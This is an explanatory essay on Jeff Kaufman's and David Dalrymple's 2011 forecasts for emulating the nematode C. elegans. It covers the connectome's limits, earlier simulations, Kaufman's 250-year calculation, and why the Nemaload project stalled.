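# Jeff Kaufman's forecasts on emulating the worm C. elegans, and the Nemaload project

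## Why a worm became a test for brain emulation

In 2011, Jeff Kaufman and David Dalrymple each published a forecast of how soon the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm one millimetre long with 302 neurons, would run on a computer. Kaufman, an American programmer who keeps a personal blog, was an outsider looking for a way to judge when a human brain might run as software. He guessed that emulating the worm would take about ten years and that no human would be emulated this century. Dalrymple, then a graduate student at MIT, was starting his own project, Nemaload, and expected to emulate the worm in two to three years.

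Kaufman first surveyed the research in *Whole Brain Emulation*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in the autumn of 2011. Dalrymple replied in the comments. On 2 November 2011 Kaufman reworked the survey into a post on his blog, *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, which quoted Dalrymple's reply at length. He returned to the subject on 25 December 2014 with *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, in response to a press report that scientists had uploaded a worm.

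### Whole brain emulation and the 2008 roadmap

Whole brain emulation means running a model of a particular brain on a computer in enough detail that the model behaves as that brain would. Uploading means emulating a particular individual, including what it has learned. A simulation is only a computer model of a typical animal of the species.

Kaufman took the idea from *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wrote up and extended the results of a workshop held in Oxford the year before, and tried to list everything a human emulation would need. They divided the work into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model with some sort of body and surroundings. Their central hypothesis was that people could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought, given a complete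 inventory of its small parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

That hypothesis also depends on an assumption Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, that the details below some level don't matter to what happens above it. An engineer can emulate an old computer by copying its logic operations while ignoring the currents in its wires. If brains have no such level, emulation may be infeasible. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the right level lay between networks of individually modelled neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take 10¹⁸ operations per second with a network of simple spiking neurons and 10²² with one that includes the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts.

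Small animals come first on their list of milestones. An early milestone is simulating a whole organism from general data about its species. Later ones are emulating an animal whose nervous system has a fixed number of cells, such as *C. elegans*, then a snail or an insect, then a mouse, and eventually a person. They saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate immediately.

### The easiest case

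C. elegans was a good candidate for emulation because biologists had studied it for decades and knew each of its neurons by name. ALML and ALMR, for instance, sense gentle touch on the left and right of the front half of the body. The worm was also the only animal with a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. John White and his colleagues in Cambridge published the map in 1986 after thirteen years of work, by the count of OpenWorm, an open-source project to model the worm.

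White's group pieced the map together from five worms, according to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, and later researchers corrected it using the original micrographs and notebooks. WormAtlas' *Neuronal Wiring*, part of an online reference on the worm's anatomy, describes a revision that added or updated more than 3,000 connections. Kaufman wrote that every worm has the same fixed pattern. This is roughly right for the neurons but less so for the synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another. WormAtlas' *Nervous System* lists about 6,400 chemical synapses and 900 gap junctions (direct electrical links), and the locations of the chemical synapses are only about 75% reproducible from one worm to the next.

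Computing power was not an obstacle. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce estimates of how much computation various neuron models need. A very simple model takes 5 operations per millisecond of simulated time, so the worm's 302 neurons need about 1.5 million operations per second, and Kaufman could fairly say that the machines of 1986 were fast enough. The detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the electrical currents across a cell's membrane, takes 1,200 operations per millisecond, or about 360 million per second for the whole worm. Dividing each neuron into many small compartments multiplies that by a thousand to ten thousand. The top of that range is a few trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of the speed Kaufman gave for the fastest supercomputer in 2011.

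The worm was useful to Kaufman as a test because emulating a human brain is so far out of reach that progress towards it is hard to see, let alone measure. For the worm, two of the usual obstacles, the lack of a map and of enough computing power, had been gone for 25 years. If nobody had emulated it, there had to be another obstacle, which would presumably apply to human brains too.

### What the wiring map leaves out

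A connectome shows that one neuron touches another. It does not show what happens next. In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* Kaufman explained the gap with a very simple model of a neuron, which goes back to McCulloch and Pitts in 1943. Each connection has a synaptic weight: positive if the first neuron excites the second, negative if it inhibits it, and larger the stronger the effect. Each neuron has a threshold, and it fires if the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than that threshold:

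w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > θ

Here each x is 1 if that input neuron is firing and 0 if it is silent, each w is the weight of its connection, and θ is the threshold.

An invented worm has three neurons, A, B and C. A senses touch on the head. C drives the muscles for crawling backward, and the worm crawls forward as long as C is silent. A connects to B and C with a weight of +1 each, and B connects to C with a weight of +2. Each neuron has a threshold of 0.5. If someone pokes the worm on the head and keeps the needle there, A fires. B receives 1, which is over its threshold, so it fires too. C receives 1 from A and 2 from B, 3 in total, so it fires and the worm backs away.

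If the weight from B to C is −2 instead of +2, A and B fire as before, but C receives 1 − 2 = −1 and doesn't fire, so the worm keeps crawling into the needle. An anatomist who traced the connections in these two worms would draw the same map for both. The strength of a connection matters as well as its sign. With a weight of −0.4 from B to C, C receives 0.6, just enough to fire, and the worm backs away again.

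Real worm neurons are messier than this. Many of them respond in a graded way, with an output that rises and falls smoothly with the input, where the model allows only firing or silence. Weights also change as the animal learns. So a full set of weights and thresholds, if somebody had one, would still be a simplification, and in 2011 nobody had one. (Newer connectomes do come with "weights", which can mislead. Those in the 2019 data that WormWiring's *Updates and News* describes come from the number and size of the synapses, so they are measures of anatomy and do not settle whether a connection excites or inhibits.)

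The missing numbers have to be measured in live animals. Electron microscopy, which was used to map the connectome, works only on dead, sliced tissue. The traditional way to measure a living neuron's electrical behaviour is to place an electrode on it by hand, and according to Asterisk a skilled experimenter can record from about three neurons at a time. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that data on the worm's electrophysiology were largely missing, probably because its neurons are so small.

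Two newer techniques offered an alternative to electrodes. Optogenetics uses genetic engineering to make neurons sensitive to light, so an experimenter can switch them on or off with a beam. Calcium imaging uses engineered proteins that glow when calcium enters a cell, which happens when a neuron is active, so a microscope camera can follow the activity. Together they allow perturbation experiments, in which an experimenter excites or silences one neuron and sees how the others respond. In the second invented worm, exciting A leaves C dark, but exciting A while silencing B makes C light up, so B must have been inhibiting C. Working out a whole nervous system this way takes a very large number of trials, which Dalrymple planned to automate in Nemaload.

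Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist working on brain scanning, saw the missing physiology as a reason to doubt that the worm was the easiest case. Kaufman wrote to him and published his reply in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*. David Hall, one of the anatomists behind the worm's wiring data, had told Hayworth that researchers did not know even the sign of many synapses (whether they excite or inhibit), and had advised against simulating the worm from the existing data. Hayworth thought the retina was a better place to start, since good models of how it works already existed and its synapses have visible features that indicate their type. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm disagreed. He pointed out that the retina had no connectome and that biologists were still arguing about its cell types, while calcium imaging and genetic manipulation were both far cheaper in worms. He added that a simulation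 could leave unknown signs blank for later experiments to fill in.

Larson had the stronger practical argument, and I think most readers of the exchange would agree, but Hayworth's objection is the one relevant to Kaufman's question.

 A simulation can run with blanks filled by guesses, and the earlier attempts that Kaufman found had done just that.

### Simulations before 2011

Many groups had modelled parts of the worm. Bryden and Cohen's *A simulation model of the locomotion controllers for the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, for example, covers only a limited set of neurons for crawling forward. Kaufman was looking for attempts to model the whole animal. His LessWrong survey lists sixteen researchers and only three projects that had tried to put the pieces together, and he described a pattern of groups working on the problem for a while and then moving on.

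NemaSys, at the University of Oregon in the late 1990s, had the most complete plan, which was to simulate the body, every neuron, every synapse and all the senses. Kaufman found no paper on the full simulation and could not tell whether the project ever got funding. OpenWorm credits it with four papers on parts of the model in 1997 and 1998. The Oregon researchers' work on chemotaxis, the worm's steering by chemical cues, gives an idea of the method. In *Neural network models of chemotaxis in the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, Ferree, Marcotte and Lockery trained artificial networks until their simulated worms steered much as real ones do.

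The Perfect *C. elegans* Project began in Japan at about the same time. Kitano, Hamahashi and Luke announced it in *The perfect C. elegans project: an initial report* (1998). Their eventual aim was a complete synthetic model of the worm's cells, covering its development and behaviour. Kaufman found nothing further from the project after that paper.

Hiroshima University's Virtual *C. elegans*, from about 2004, got furthest. It was meant to respond to touch as a real worm does, backing away from a gentle touch on the front of its body and moving forward when touched on the rear. *A Dynamic Body Model of the Nematode C. elegans with a Touch-response Circuit* (Suzuki, Tsuji and Ohtake, 2005) describes the model. Two wave generators run constantly, one feeding the neurons for forward crawling and the other those for backward crawling. Six touch neurons connect to both groups. A touch on the front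 suppresses the forward wave, so only the backward wave reaches the muscles of a jointed, twelve-link body. The circuit's neurons are graded, meaning their outputs vary continuously between 0 and 1, along an S-shaped curve.

For this to work, the connections between the touch neurons and the rest needed suitable weights, but the group wrote that it was "impossible to measure these values by biological experiments". They used a genetic algorithm instead. This starts with many random sets of weights, runs the circuit with each, and scores how close the result comes to the desired behaviour. It keeps the best sets, mixes them and makes small random changes to produce a new generation, and repeats until the scores are good enough. The Hiroshima program adjusted the weights of 47 chemical synapses and 9 gap junctions, and scored the circuit's responses to touch on the front, touch on the rear,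 and no touch.

Kaufman called this step "kind of cheating", because the weights came from a search for values that would work, not from the worm. The circuit passes its result to eight neurons, so three cases give at most 24 target values, and the algorithm could adjust 56 weights to match them. Many different sets of weights could pass, and nothing in the procedure favours a real worm's set. The group then tested the model with touches on the front and rear, the same situations it had tuned the weights for. The simulated worm's retreat from a poke therefore shows mainly that the search succeeded.

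Other results from the group are harder to dismiss. In *A Dynamic Body Model of the Nematode C. elegans with Neural Oscillators*, Suzuki, Goto and colleagues (2005) disabled classes of neurons in their model to match known mutant worms that move abnormally, and the model's movements resembled those of the mutants. This is some evidence for the layout of the circuit, but similar movements are not enough to determine the individual weights. The group also aimed to study how the worm controls its muscles, and any weights that work may be good enough for that purpose. Kaufman was judging their work as emulation, for which the weights are most of what researchers have to discover.

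## Kaufman's forecast: ten years for the worm, no human this century

Kaufman began his survey expecting that somebody had simulated the whole worm. He found three unfinished attempts, and concluded in *Whole Brain Emulation* that human emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away. In the follow-up blog post, *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, he made a weaker claim: "I don't think we'll be uploading anyone in this century." In 2021 he said he had walked back his first estimate after the comments on the survey.

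Kaufman's view had changed less than his new wording suggests. The wording commits him only to the 89 years from 2011 to 2100, but the calculation behind it still came to 250 years. When a LessWrong reader asked what he had learned from the comments, he said he had found out about Dalrymple, OpenWorm and two newer models of the worm's body, but that learning who was working on the problem had not changed his view of how hard or how distant emulation was. He was more open in the blog post about what could make the forecast wrong. Research might speed up through "some sort of intelligence amplification", or all progress might stop as cheap fossil fuels ran out.

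### How he got to 250 years

One commenter took "hundreds of years" to be shorthand for having no route to the goal. Kaufman had in fact worked it out. He gave the calculation in a comment under the survey and then, with one number changed, in the blog post:

human time = (difficulty ratio / boost) × (years spent on the worm + years left)

The difficulty ratio is how much more discovery and innovation a human would take than a worm, which Kaufman guessed at 100. The boost is how much faster the work would go if early successes drew in more researchers, which he guessed at 10. People had been trying to simulate the worm for at least 15 years, and he thought they would probably need about ten more. That gives (100 / 10) × (15 + 10) = 250 years, or 2,500 without the boost. In the earlier comment he had counted from 1986, when the connectome came out, which gives 25 years spent so far and a total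 of 350. He added that the error bars were very wide.

The table shows how the answer moves with the inputs. Only the top two rows are Kaufman's.

| Case | Difficulty ratio | Boost | Years on the worm | Years for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | 100 | 10 | 15 + 10 | 250 |
| LessWrong comment | 100 | 10 | 25 + 10 | 350 |
| Human 10 times harder than worm | 10 | 10 | 15 + 10 | 25 |
| Human 1,000 times harder than worm | 1,000 | 10 | 15 + 10 | 2,500 |
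| Hundredfold boost | 100 | 100 | 15 + 10 | 25 |
| Worm solved at the end of 2026 | 100 | 10 | 15 + 15 | 300 |

Shifting the start date by a decade adds 40% to the total. Changing the ratio from 100 to 10 cuts 250 years to 25, which would have put the first uploaded human in about 2036. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the ratio, which Kaufman did not derive from anything. The 100 is his guess at how much more people would have to invent, not a comparison of neuron counts. By his own figure, a human brain has about a hundred billion neurons, more than 300 million times as many as the worm.

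Kaufman's claim that no human will be uploaded this century is easier to defend than his estimate of 250 years. With the other inputs unchanged, the ratio would have to be about 36 or lower for a human upload to arrive by 2100. Halving his ratio would put the upload 125 years away, still after 2100.

The formula is also very sensitive to delays with the worm, since each extra year adds ten to the estimate for humans. A commenter found it strange that not yet having an uploaded worm should move the human date by centuries, when one might easily appear within a decade or two. The commenter argued that an estimate that changes so much on so little must be very uncertain. With the worm still unsolved at the end of 2026, the formula gives at least 300 years for humans. Even that is optimistic, because it includes a tenfold boost that Kaufman expected only after some initial success.

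### Computing power

Kaufman left computers and scanning technology out of the ratio because both seemed to be improving quickly on their own. He dealt with computing in a separate footnote. The roadmap's figure for the more detailed kind of human emulation was 10²² operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer of the day, Fujitsu's K Computer, ran at nearly 10¹⁶. TOP500's *Highlights* (2011), from the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, gives its speed as 8.162 × 10¹⁵. The gap is a factor of about a million, or twenty doublings. Kaufman used Moore's law in its popular sense, that computers double in speed every eighteen months, though it began as an observation about the number of transistors on a chip. At that rate, twenty doublings take thirty years, until about 2041.

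He had trouble imagining that Moore's law would last that long, which fits poorly with his leaving computers out of the ratio because they were doing fine. By the end of 2014, in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, he thought Moore's law was doing "much worse" than in 2011 and that this made the prospects for whole brain emulation "substantially worse".

He was right that the pace would slow, but it has slowed only a little. The fastest machine on the November 2026 list is LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It is about 270 times as fast as the K Computer, which amounts to eight doublings in a little over fifteen years, or one every 23 months. Doubling every eighteen months would have produced a machine nearly five times faster. At the pace since 2011, the twelve more doublings needed to reach 10²² operations per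 second would take until about 2050.

The ranking may miss some of the largest machines. It gained only 27 new systems in November, a record low. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres taking up the new hardware.

A nine-year delay hardly matters to a 250-year forecast. It might not matter at all, since the roadmap's figure for simple spiking neurons was 10¹⁸, and on paper LineShine is already fast enough for that. If simple neurons are enough, human brain emulation is now roughly where worm emulation was in 1986, with the computer ready and the measurements missing. Slower chip progress would determine the outcome only if an emulation needs more detailed neurons and progress stops well short of 10²².

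### Whether the worm is a guide to the human

Most of the argument in the comments under the survey was about the ratio. One commenter brought up the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA, which went slowly for years and then sped up. The commenter wrote that it was as if 90% of the real work had been developing the right methods. If emulation is similar, the years of slow progress on the worm can't simply be multiplied to estimate the time needed for larger brains, because the methods that finally work on the worm will also solve much of the problem for those brains.

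Kaufman replied that he had been talking about methods all along. He thought finishing the worm would be only about 1% of the work of developing the methods for a human. The commenter answered that this was an intuition without good evidence, so Kaufman listed the evidence he had. Worms are transparent, and thin enough that chemicals easily reach the whole animal. Researchers can fully characterise their inputs and outputs. Their neural structure doesn't change while they are alive and behaving, and they don't learn very much. He agreed that this was not strong evidence and said he would like a better estimate.

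The list gives good reasons to think worms are easier, but it doesn't show how much easier. A ratio of 20 would fit it as well as 100 does, and would give 50 years. Transparency and thinness mostly help with getting signals in and out of the neurons, so they shouldn't count towards the ratio if scanning technology is advancing on its own, as assumed in the blog post. The points about learning and changing structure are stronger, because people learn all the time and a human emulation that couldn't would soon stop behaving like the original.

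Another commenter thought the individual cell was the hard part. Nobody understands all the processes inside a neuron that affect its firing, and that problem is much the same whether an animal has 302 neurons or billions. On this view, a correct worm emulation would arrive late, when researchers were already close to emulating larger brains. Human emulation would follow soon after, so the ratio would be not far above 1. Fifteen more years without a worm emulation fit this account as well as they fit Kaufman's.

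But understanding one animal's cells may not help much with another's. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, a real upload of a fruit fly would require experimenters to study each of the thousands of types of neuron in its brain with electrodes, one living cell at a time. A finished worm emulation would not spare them that work, and a human brain would presumably require more of it.

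A reader of the fly post argued that the worm may be an unusually demanding case. Each neuron in a network of a hundred has a specialised job, so a model has to get every one right, whereas neurons in a network of a hundred thousand are more interchangeable and the wiring explains more of the behaviour. If so, a larger brain might tolerate cruder models of its cells, and the difficulty of emulation would rise much more slowly than the brain's size. Another reader objected that large brains tolerate random errors better than systematic ones. A tiny amount of LSD can change how a whole human brain behaves, so a model that left out one important signalling pathway could seem accurate until that pathway mattered. Some systems in large brains also depend on relatively few neurons.

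Work on the worm alone can't settle any of this. One commenter pointed out in 2011 that it would be more troubling for human emulation if a worm emulation had worked for a decade and there had been no progress on the next animal up, such as a snail. Kaufman would then have had something to measure. Instead, he had to guess the ratio of difficulty between emulating two brains before anyone had emulated even one.

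### The worm forecast in 2021

Kaufman's ten years for the worm ended in 2021. He had written that there would "probably" be a simulation by about then, but he gave no probability, so the forecast can't be scored like one with a stated percentage. It was still wrong, and he acknowledged this in a LessWrong discussion that year, where he recalled expecting the result around 2021 and called it "nowhere near on track".

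By 2021 Kaufman was applying a stricter standard than the one in his 2011 post. He now meant teaching a worm something, uploading it and checking that the copy still behaved as taught. The 2011 post says only "a nematode simulation", which could be a model of a typical worm. The forecast was still wrong under that looser wording. Models with guessed weights already existed in 2011, so he was clearly waiting for something better, and Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) still describes nematode simulation as an open problem.

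The same discussion produced the most sustained attack on his reasoning. A commenter compared the worm to landing a rocket on its tail. An airliner first landed automatically in 1964, and a rocket could surely have used similar guidance soon afterwards, but SpaceX first managed it in 2015, after spending billions of dollars. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised such a landing by 1980 and failed, the commenter asked, would anyone have concluded that it was centuries away? (Another reader pointed out that an experimental rocket called the DC-X had done it in 1993, on a budget of about $60 million.)

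Kaufman rejected the comparison, answering that using the worm to estimate the date for humans was more like using progress on landing rockets to estimate the date of a self-sustaining colony on Mars. This describes his method fairly, but it also shows how little evidence supports such an estimate, since a Mars colony also needs many things that nobody learns about by landing rockets.

The commenter then asked whether Kaufman would still feel safe saying that human emulation was 58 years away, at the end of the century, if someone demonstrated convincing emulated worms in 2042. Kaufman said he would expect it to take at least that long. The challenges were far larger for humans, and if it took over 40 years to get from the first attempts at simulation to a full worm upload, that would be a reason to push the human date back. He did not return to the multiplication. By that formula, with the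 clock starting in the mid-1990s, human emulation would come about 460 years after a worm solved in 2042. The 58 years is only the minimum gap he needed for his forecast of no human emulation this century to hold.

More broadly, the commenter complained that worm research had far less money behind it than chip development. Small teams had worked on the worm with limited tools, while the chip industry had spent hundreds of billions on improving its products. The commenter compared extrapolating from the small teams to asking in 1860, before the heavy industry needed to dig subway tunnels existed, how many New York would have in 1940. Another participant thought progress would come suddenly rather than gradually, so a lack of visible progress would mean only that the sudden advance hadn't happened yet.

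This is a good objection to the way Kaufman counted years. His formula treats 15 calendar years as 15 years of work, but the efforts in his survey were small and intermittent, so the actual work may have been much less. The formula does account for money in the boost, and raising the boost from tenfold to a hundredfold lowers the result to 25 years.

The timing of the money is harder to predict. When challenged to offer a better way to predict the arrival of technologies that need many breakthroughs, the commenter proposed asking whether a technology already works in the laboratory, whether it would earn more than it costs, whether regulation would slow it down, and whether it has a large market that would adopt it rapidly once it took off. Uploading a worm does badly on these questions, since the commenter thought the optical tools were still prototypes and the result would not be worth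 the tens of millions of dollars it would probably cost. Human uploading would do very well, but only after somebody had shown that it was feasible, perhaps with a small piece of human brain tissue. The commenter admitted that the method could not predict technologies that depend on a true breakthrough, such as the laser, and the participant who expected a step admitted that this didn't really help with the timing. Their arguments give good reason to distrust Kaufman's 250 years, but they don't supply another date.

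Kaufman's 2021 comments appear to be his last on the forecast dates. In March 2026, after the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, a commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, probably Kaufman, called the parallels with the claims about nematodes twelve years earlier "depressing".

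## Dalrymple's forecast and what happened to Nemaload

Dalrymple agreed that the earlier simulations had fallen well short of emulation, but he blamed the data they started from. In his reply to Kaufman's survey, posted under the username davidad, he compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component symbol erased. Such a diagram would show which points connect, but not whether a resistor, a battery or a transistor sits between them, so an engineer couldn't rebuild the device from it. Dalrymple allowed that finer electron microscopy with better stains might reveal more, but nobody knew which properties of a neuron mattered, even in the worm.

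Dalrymple wanted to find the missing components by perturbing single neurons in living worms thousands of times. Watching the neurons would not be enough, because if neurons B and C always light up together, B may be exciting C, or a third neuron may be exciting both. Exciting B on its own is a way to find out. Twelve years later, *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023) made much the same argument, and added that experimenters must perturb combinations of inputs as well as single ones. The worm's 302 neurons make 45,451 pairs, too many to work through by hand. He planned to have a statistical model choose each perturbation based on the results so far.

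Part of this already worked. Scientific American's *The Smallest Mind* describes a system built by Andrew Leifer, a graduate student at Harvard, and his colleagues. They used optogenetics to make freely swimming worms stop, start or lay eggs by aiming lasers at individual neurons. Software found the target in the microscope image and pointed the laser to within 30 microns. Leifer also hoped to eventually produce a computer model of the entire nervous system. His group controlled chosen neurons and watched how the worm moved, but Dalrymple also needed to record from all the other neurons.

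### The planned machine

Petr Baudiš, who was helping with the project, divided its work into four stages with feedback between them in his talk *Mind Uploading in C. Elegans*. The team would first engineer worms whose neurons glowed when active and also responded to light, so that the same optical equipment could read from and write to them.

The team planned to excite chosen neurons using two-photon digital holography, in which a computer-controlled hologram shapes a laser beam so that it lands on the selected cells. The light-sensitive protein responds only where it absorbs two photons almost simultaneously. This happens where the beam is most concentrated, so the neurons above and below the target are not excited.

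Meanwhile, a microscope would track the worm and film the rest of its neurons in three dimensions. Baudiš listed two ways to do this. Light-field microscopy uses an array of tiny lenses so that a computer can reconstruct a whole volume from a single camera frame. Light-sheet microscopy illuminates one thin slice at a time.

The machine would then fit a model of the nervous system to the recordings and use it to pick the next experiment. Suppose two sets of weights explain every recording so far but predict different results when neuron A is excited and neuron B is silenced. That experiment is worth doing next because the result will count against at least one set. The machine would repeat these steps automatically until the model could predict how the worm's neurons respond.

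Dalrymple thought the worm suited this treatment because it is transparent and easy to engineer, and individuals are almost genetically identical. He also listed difficulties: the round body bends light like a lens, the neurons lie at different depths, and the nervous system has little symmetry. He expected clever optics and computation to overcome these. Baudiš was more worried, because fast, sharp three-dimensional microscopy was difficult and expensive, modelling was still very imprecise, and the team had "no clue" how to account for hormones.

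### What a finished worm would have shown about humans

Writing as davidad (2012) in *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience*, Dalrymple still planned in April 2012 to make the worm the subject of his doctoral thesis at Harvard, where he had moved from MIT the year before. He expected the emulation to run in real time on a laptop, or on a few servers if he was unlucky. He thought the simulated body and surroundings would need more than five times as much computing power as the nervous system.

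One commenter suggested that success would place a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to emulate a human. Dalrymple thought it would persuade only people who already believed uploading was not that hard. He expected sceptics to adjust their arguments, perhaps by pointing out that worm neurons don't spike or that he hadn't modelled learning. But he claimed that the worm would supply hard data, and that an upper limit for humans based on it would be right to within a factor of ten or a hundred.

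That margin looks too narrow. Scaling up from worm to human by the number of neurons multiplies the worm's requirement by 330 million, while scaling by synapses multiplies it by as much as 125 billion. The synapse figure assumes that the worm has about 8,000 synapses, as Dalrymple thought, and that a human has up to a quadrillion, the figure in Asterisk. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 400, and neither accounts for the possibility that a human neuron needs a more detailed model.

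### Two to three years

Dalrymple called himself a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, and admitted that this made him prone to "ridiculously near-future dates". He expected to finish his work on the worm in two to three years, and wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. Kaufman quoted the reply in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* but kept his own guess of about ten years.

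The writer gwern asked Dalrymple for a version of his forecast to enter on PredictionBook, a website for recording predictions. Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist on 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance that one would exist on 1 January 2020.

By these numbers, missing the first date should barely have lowered his confidence in meeting the second. He put the chance of missing the first date at 24% and of missing both at 0.2%. So if there was no simulation by June 2014, he should still have been 99.2% sure of one within the next five and a half years. Most people would take a missed deadline as a sign that the problem was harder than they had thought.

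A commenter objected that something might disrupt civilisation before 2020, and that a risk of only 2% per century would account for roughly all of the remaining 0.2%. Dalrymple then assigned 0.04% to any event that disrupted neuroscience, including the collapse of civilisation, and 0.16% to the worm being so hard to emulate that the work took eight years. He assigned no probability to running out of money, or to other researchers choosing to work on something else.

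The same commenter suspected the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Dalrymple accepted this completely, but said that knowing about the fallacy didn't make it go away. The commenter suggested taking 10 to 15 percentage points off any forecast about technology. Another reader asked to bet with Dalrymple at his stated odds of 99.8%, which would have required Dalrymple to risk $499 to win $1. He did not accept the offer in the thread.

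It was also unclear what "complete" meant. gwern pointed out that a simulation might seem finished except for some behaviour that never appeared. Dalrymple replied that the X Prize Foundation, which runs technology competitions, usually needs months to turn even a fairly clear goal into objective rules. He didn't intend to do that work, because his own test was whether the result felt satisfying to him. That test would have made a near miss very hard to judge, but none occurred. At the end of 2014 Kaufman wrote in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* that not much had changed in worm simulation since 2011, and the problem was still open in 2020.

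The Brier score is one way to score such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | Complete functional simulation by 8 June 2014 | 76% | 0.58 |
| Dalrymple | Complete functional simulation by 1 January 2020 | 99.8% | 0.996 |
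| LessWrong commenter | No whole brain emulation of the worm by 2015 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Coin flip | Any of these | 50% | 0.25 |

Taking off the full 15 points would have improved Dalrymple's scores to 0.37 and 0.72, still worse than a coin flip. The commenter who did so much better based his argument on doctoral students rather than worms. He reasoned that they are wildly optimistic in their first year or two, and expected Dalrymple to graduate after five or six years with something far from the original goal. His claim was a little easier to get right, since an emulation is harder to achieve than a functional simulation. Dalrymple's two forecasts were about the same event, so they amount to one large mistake and are weak evidence about his judgement in general.

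In the 2011 thread, gwern linked to the two forecasts on PredictionBook, entries 4123 and 4124, and another reader later reported that both had been judged wrong. The LessWrong user niconiconi published a widely read retrospective in 2021 with the same main title as Kaufman's survey, *Whole Brain Emulation*. In it, niconiconi incorrectly wrote that nobody had ever recorded the forecasts on PredictionBook.

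### When the project ended

niconiconi also wrote that Dalrymple left the project in 2012, and Asterisk gives the same year. But 2012 is when he went on leave from Harvard to work on the worm independently, with a grant from the Thiel Foundation, according to 33rd Square's *David Dalrymple On Project NEMALOAD* (2013). The two departures may have become confused. On his CV, Dalrymple dates the Thiel-funded work to 2012–2013, when he was coordinating laboratories at MIT, the University of California, San Francisco, and the University of Vienna. In July 2013 33rd Square's *David Dalrymple Update On Project NEMALOAD* (2013) reported on his demonstration of Nemashow, a browser app for viewing recordings of the worm's neural activity in 3D.

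The most recent update on Project Nemaload's page on GitHub, a site for sharing software, is from 30 April 2014, to a program for working out a worm's posture from microscope images. That is the latest the project could have ended. The next nine repositories were all last updated between June and November 2013, and the page describes the project as "circa 2011–2013". OpenWorm gives October 2013 as the end date. Dalrymple spent 2014 at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers, and then as an engineer at Twitter. Nemaload therefore almost certainly ended in the last months of 2013, and the April update was leftover work.

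Nobody seems to have announced an end to Nemaload. On 27 December 2014, in the comments on his own post, Kaufman wrote that he believed Dalrymple was no longer working on the worm and that the project had stalled. The last news was a year old and the code had not changed since April. Kaufman had found a 2013 survey, co-written by Dalrymple, of methods for recording from neurons, but it seemed to rest mostly on theory and other people's work. It is also the only publication listed on Dalrymple's page at the Synthetic Neurobiology Group, Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT.

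The team never built the automated machine. Baudiš lists its work as theory, the Nemashow viewer, cleaned-up data on neuron positions and some basic image processing. *David Dalrymple*, a biography from Protocol Labs, a later employer, credits the collaboration with a paper in the journal Nature Methods. This is probably *Simultaneous whole-animal 3D imaging of neuronal activity using light-field microscopy* (Prevedel, Yoon and colleagues, 2014), first released in May of that year. Boyden was one of its senior authors, but Dalrymple was not an author. Prevedel, Yoon and colleagues recorded activity throughout an entire worm, finely enough to distinguish single neurons. That was a large part of what Nemaload's imaging stage needed, and it came within the two to three years Dalrymple had allowed for the whole project.

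### Money, difficulty and careers

Dalrymple's shortest explanation was a lack of money. He wrote that with a million dollars of initial funding he "wouldn't have had to cancel the project". In the discussion of the 2021 retrospective, he estimated that the project had received about $10,000 from Google co-founder Larry Page and about $100,000 from Peter Thiel, the investor behind the Thiel Foundation, of the roughly $1 million he thought it needed. Thiel then lost interest.

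The funding shortage was real, but the figure of a million is less certain because it comes from Dalrymple, who expected to finish in two to three years. People underestimate budgets much as they underestimate schedules.

There is good evidence that the work was also harder than Dalrymple expected. According to Asterisk, the tools for seeing what happens inside neurons either didn't exist in 2013 or weren't ready for practical use. Brighter calcium indicators came out between 2013 and 2015, and much faster light-sheet microscopes in 2014 and 2015. Dalrymple said in 2021 that he had been overconfident about how easy Nemaload would be, especially with the microscopy and machine learning of 2012. He considered it necessary to combine imaging of the full nervous system with controlled stimulation of single cells, and he still knew of no publication that had done so. Experimenters have since come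 much closer.

He thought he had been even more overconfident in assuming that people would carry on with the work. By his account, very little happened between 2014 and 2017. Once or twice, a summer student in Boyden's laboratory looked into it for a month, which he guessed was 3–8% of the world's total effort. If so, the total for those four years was between one and six years of one person's time.

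Dalrymple's best guess was that nobody assigned a doctoral student or postdoc to Nemaload because it would have been bad for their careers. He listed three things that make a life-science project attractive to an academic, and thought the project did poorly on all of them.

One is that the project should need an advance only in the academic's own narrow specialism. Nemaload needed advances in at least six specialisms, including genetic engineering, optics, computer vision and the automated design of experiments.

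Another is a good chance of a scientifically interesting result, or at least of a method that other laboratories want. A finished upload would mainly have shown that the worm's neural dynamics encode what it has learned, which most biologists already believe. A partial upload would be worth even less. Dalrymple imagined a researcher announcing that neural activity can predict whether a worm is searching for food, which anyone can see by looking at the worm. Biologists who want to study a particular circuit can make just its few neurons glow, which is cheaper.

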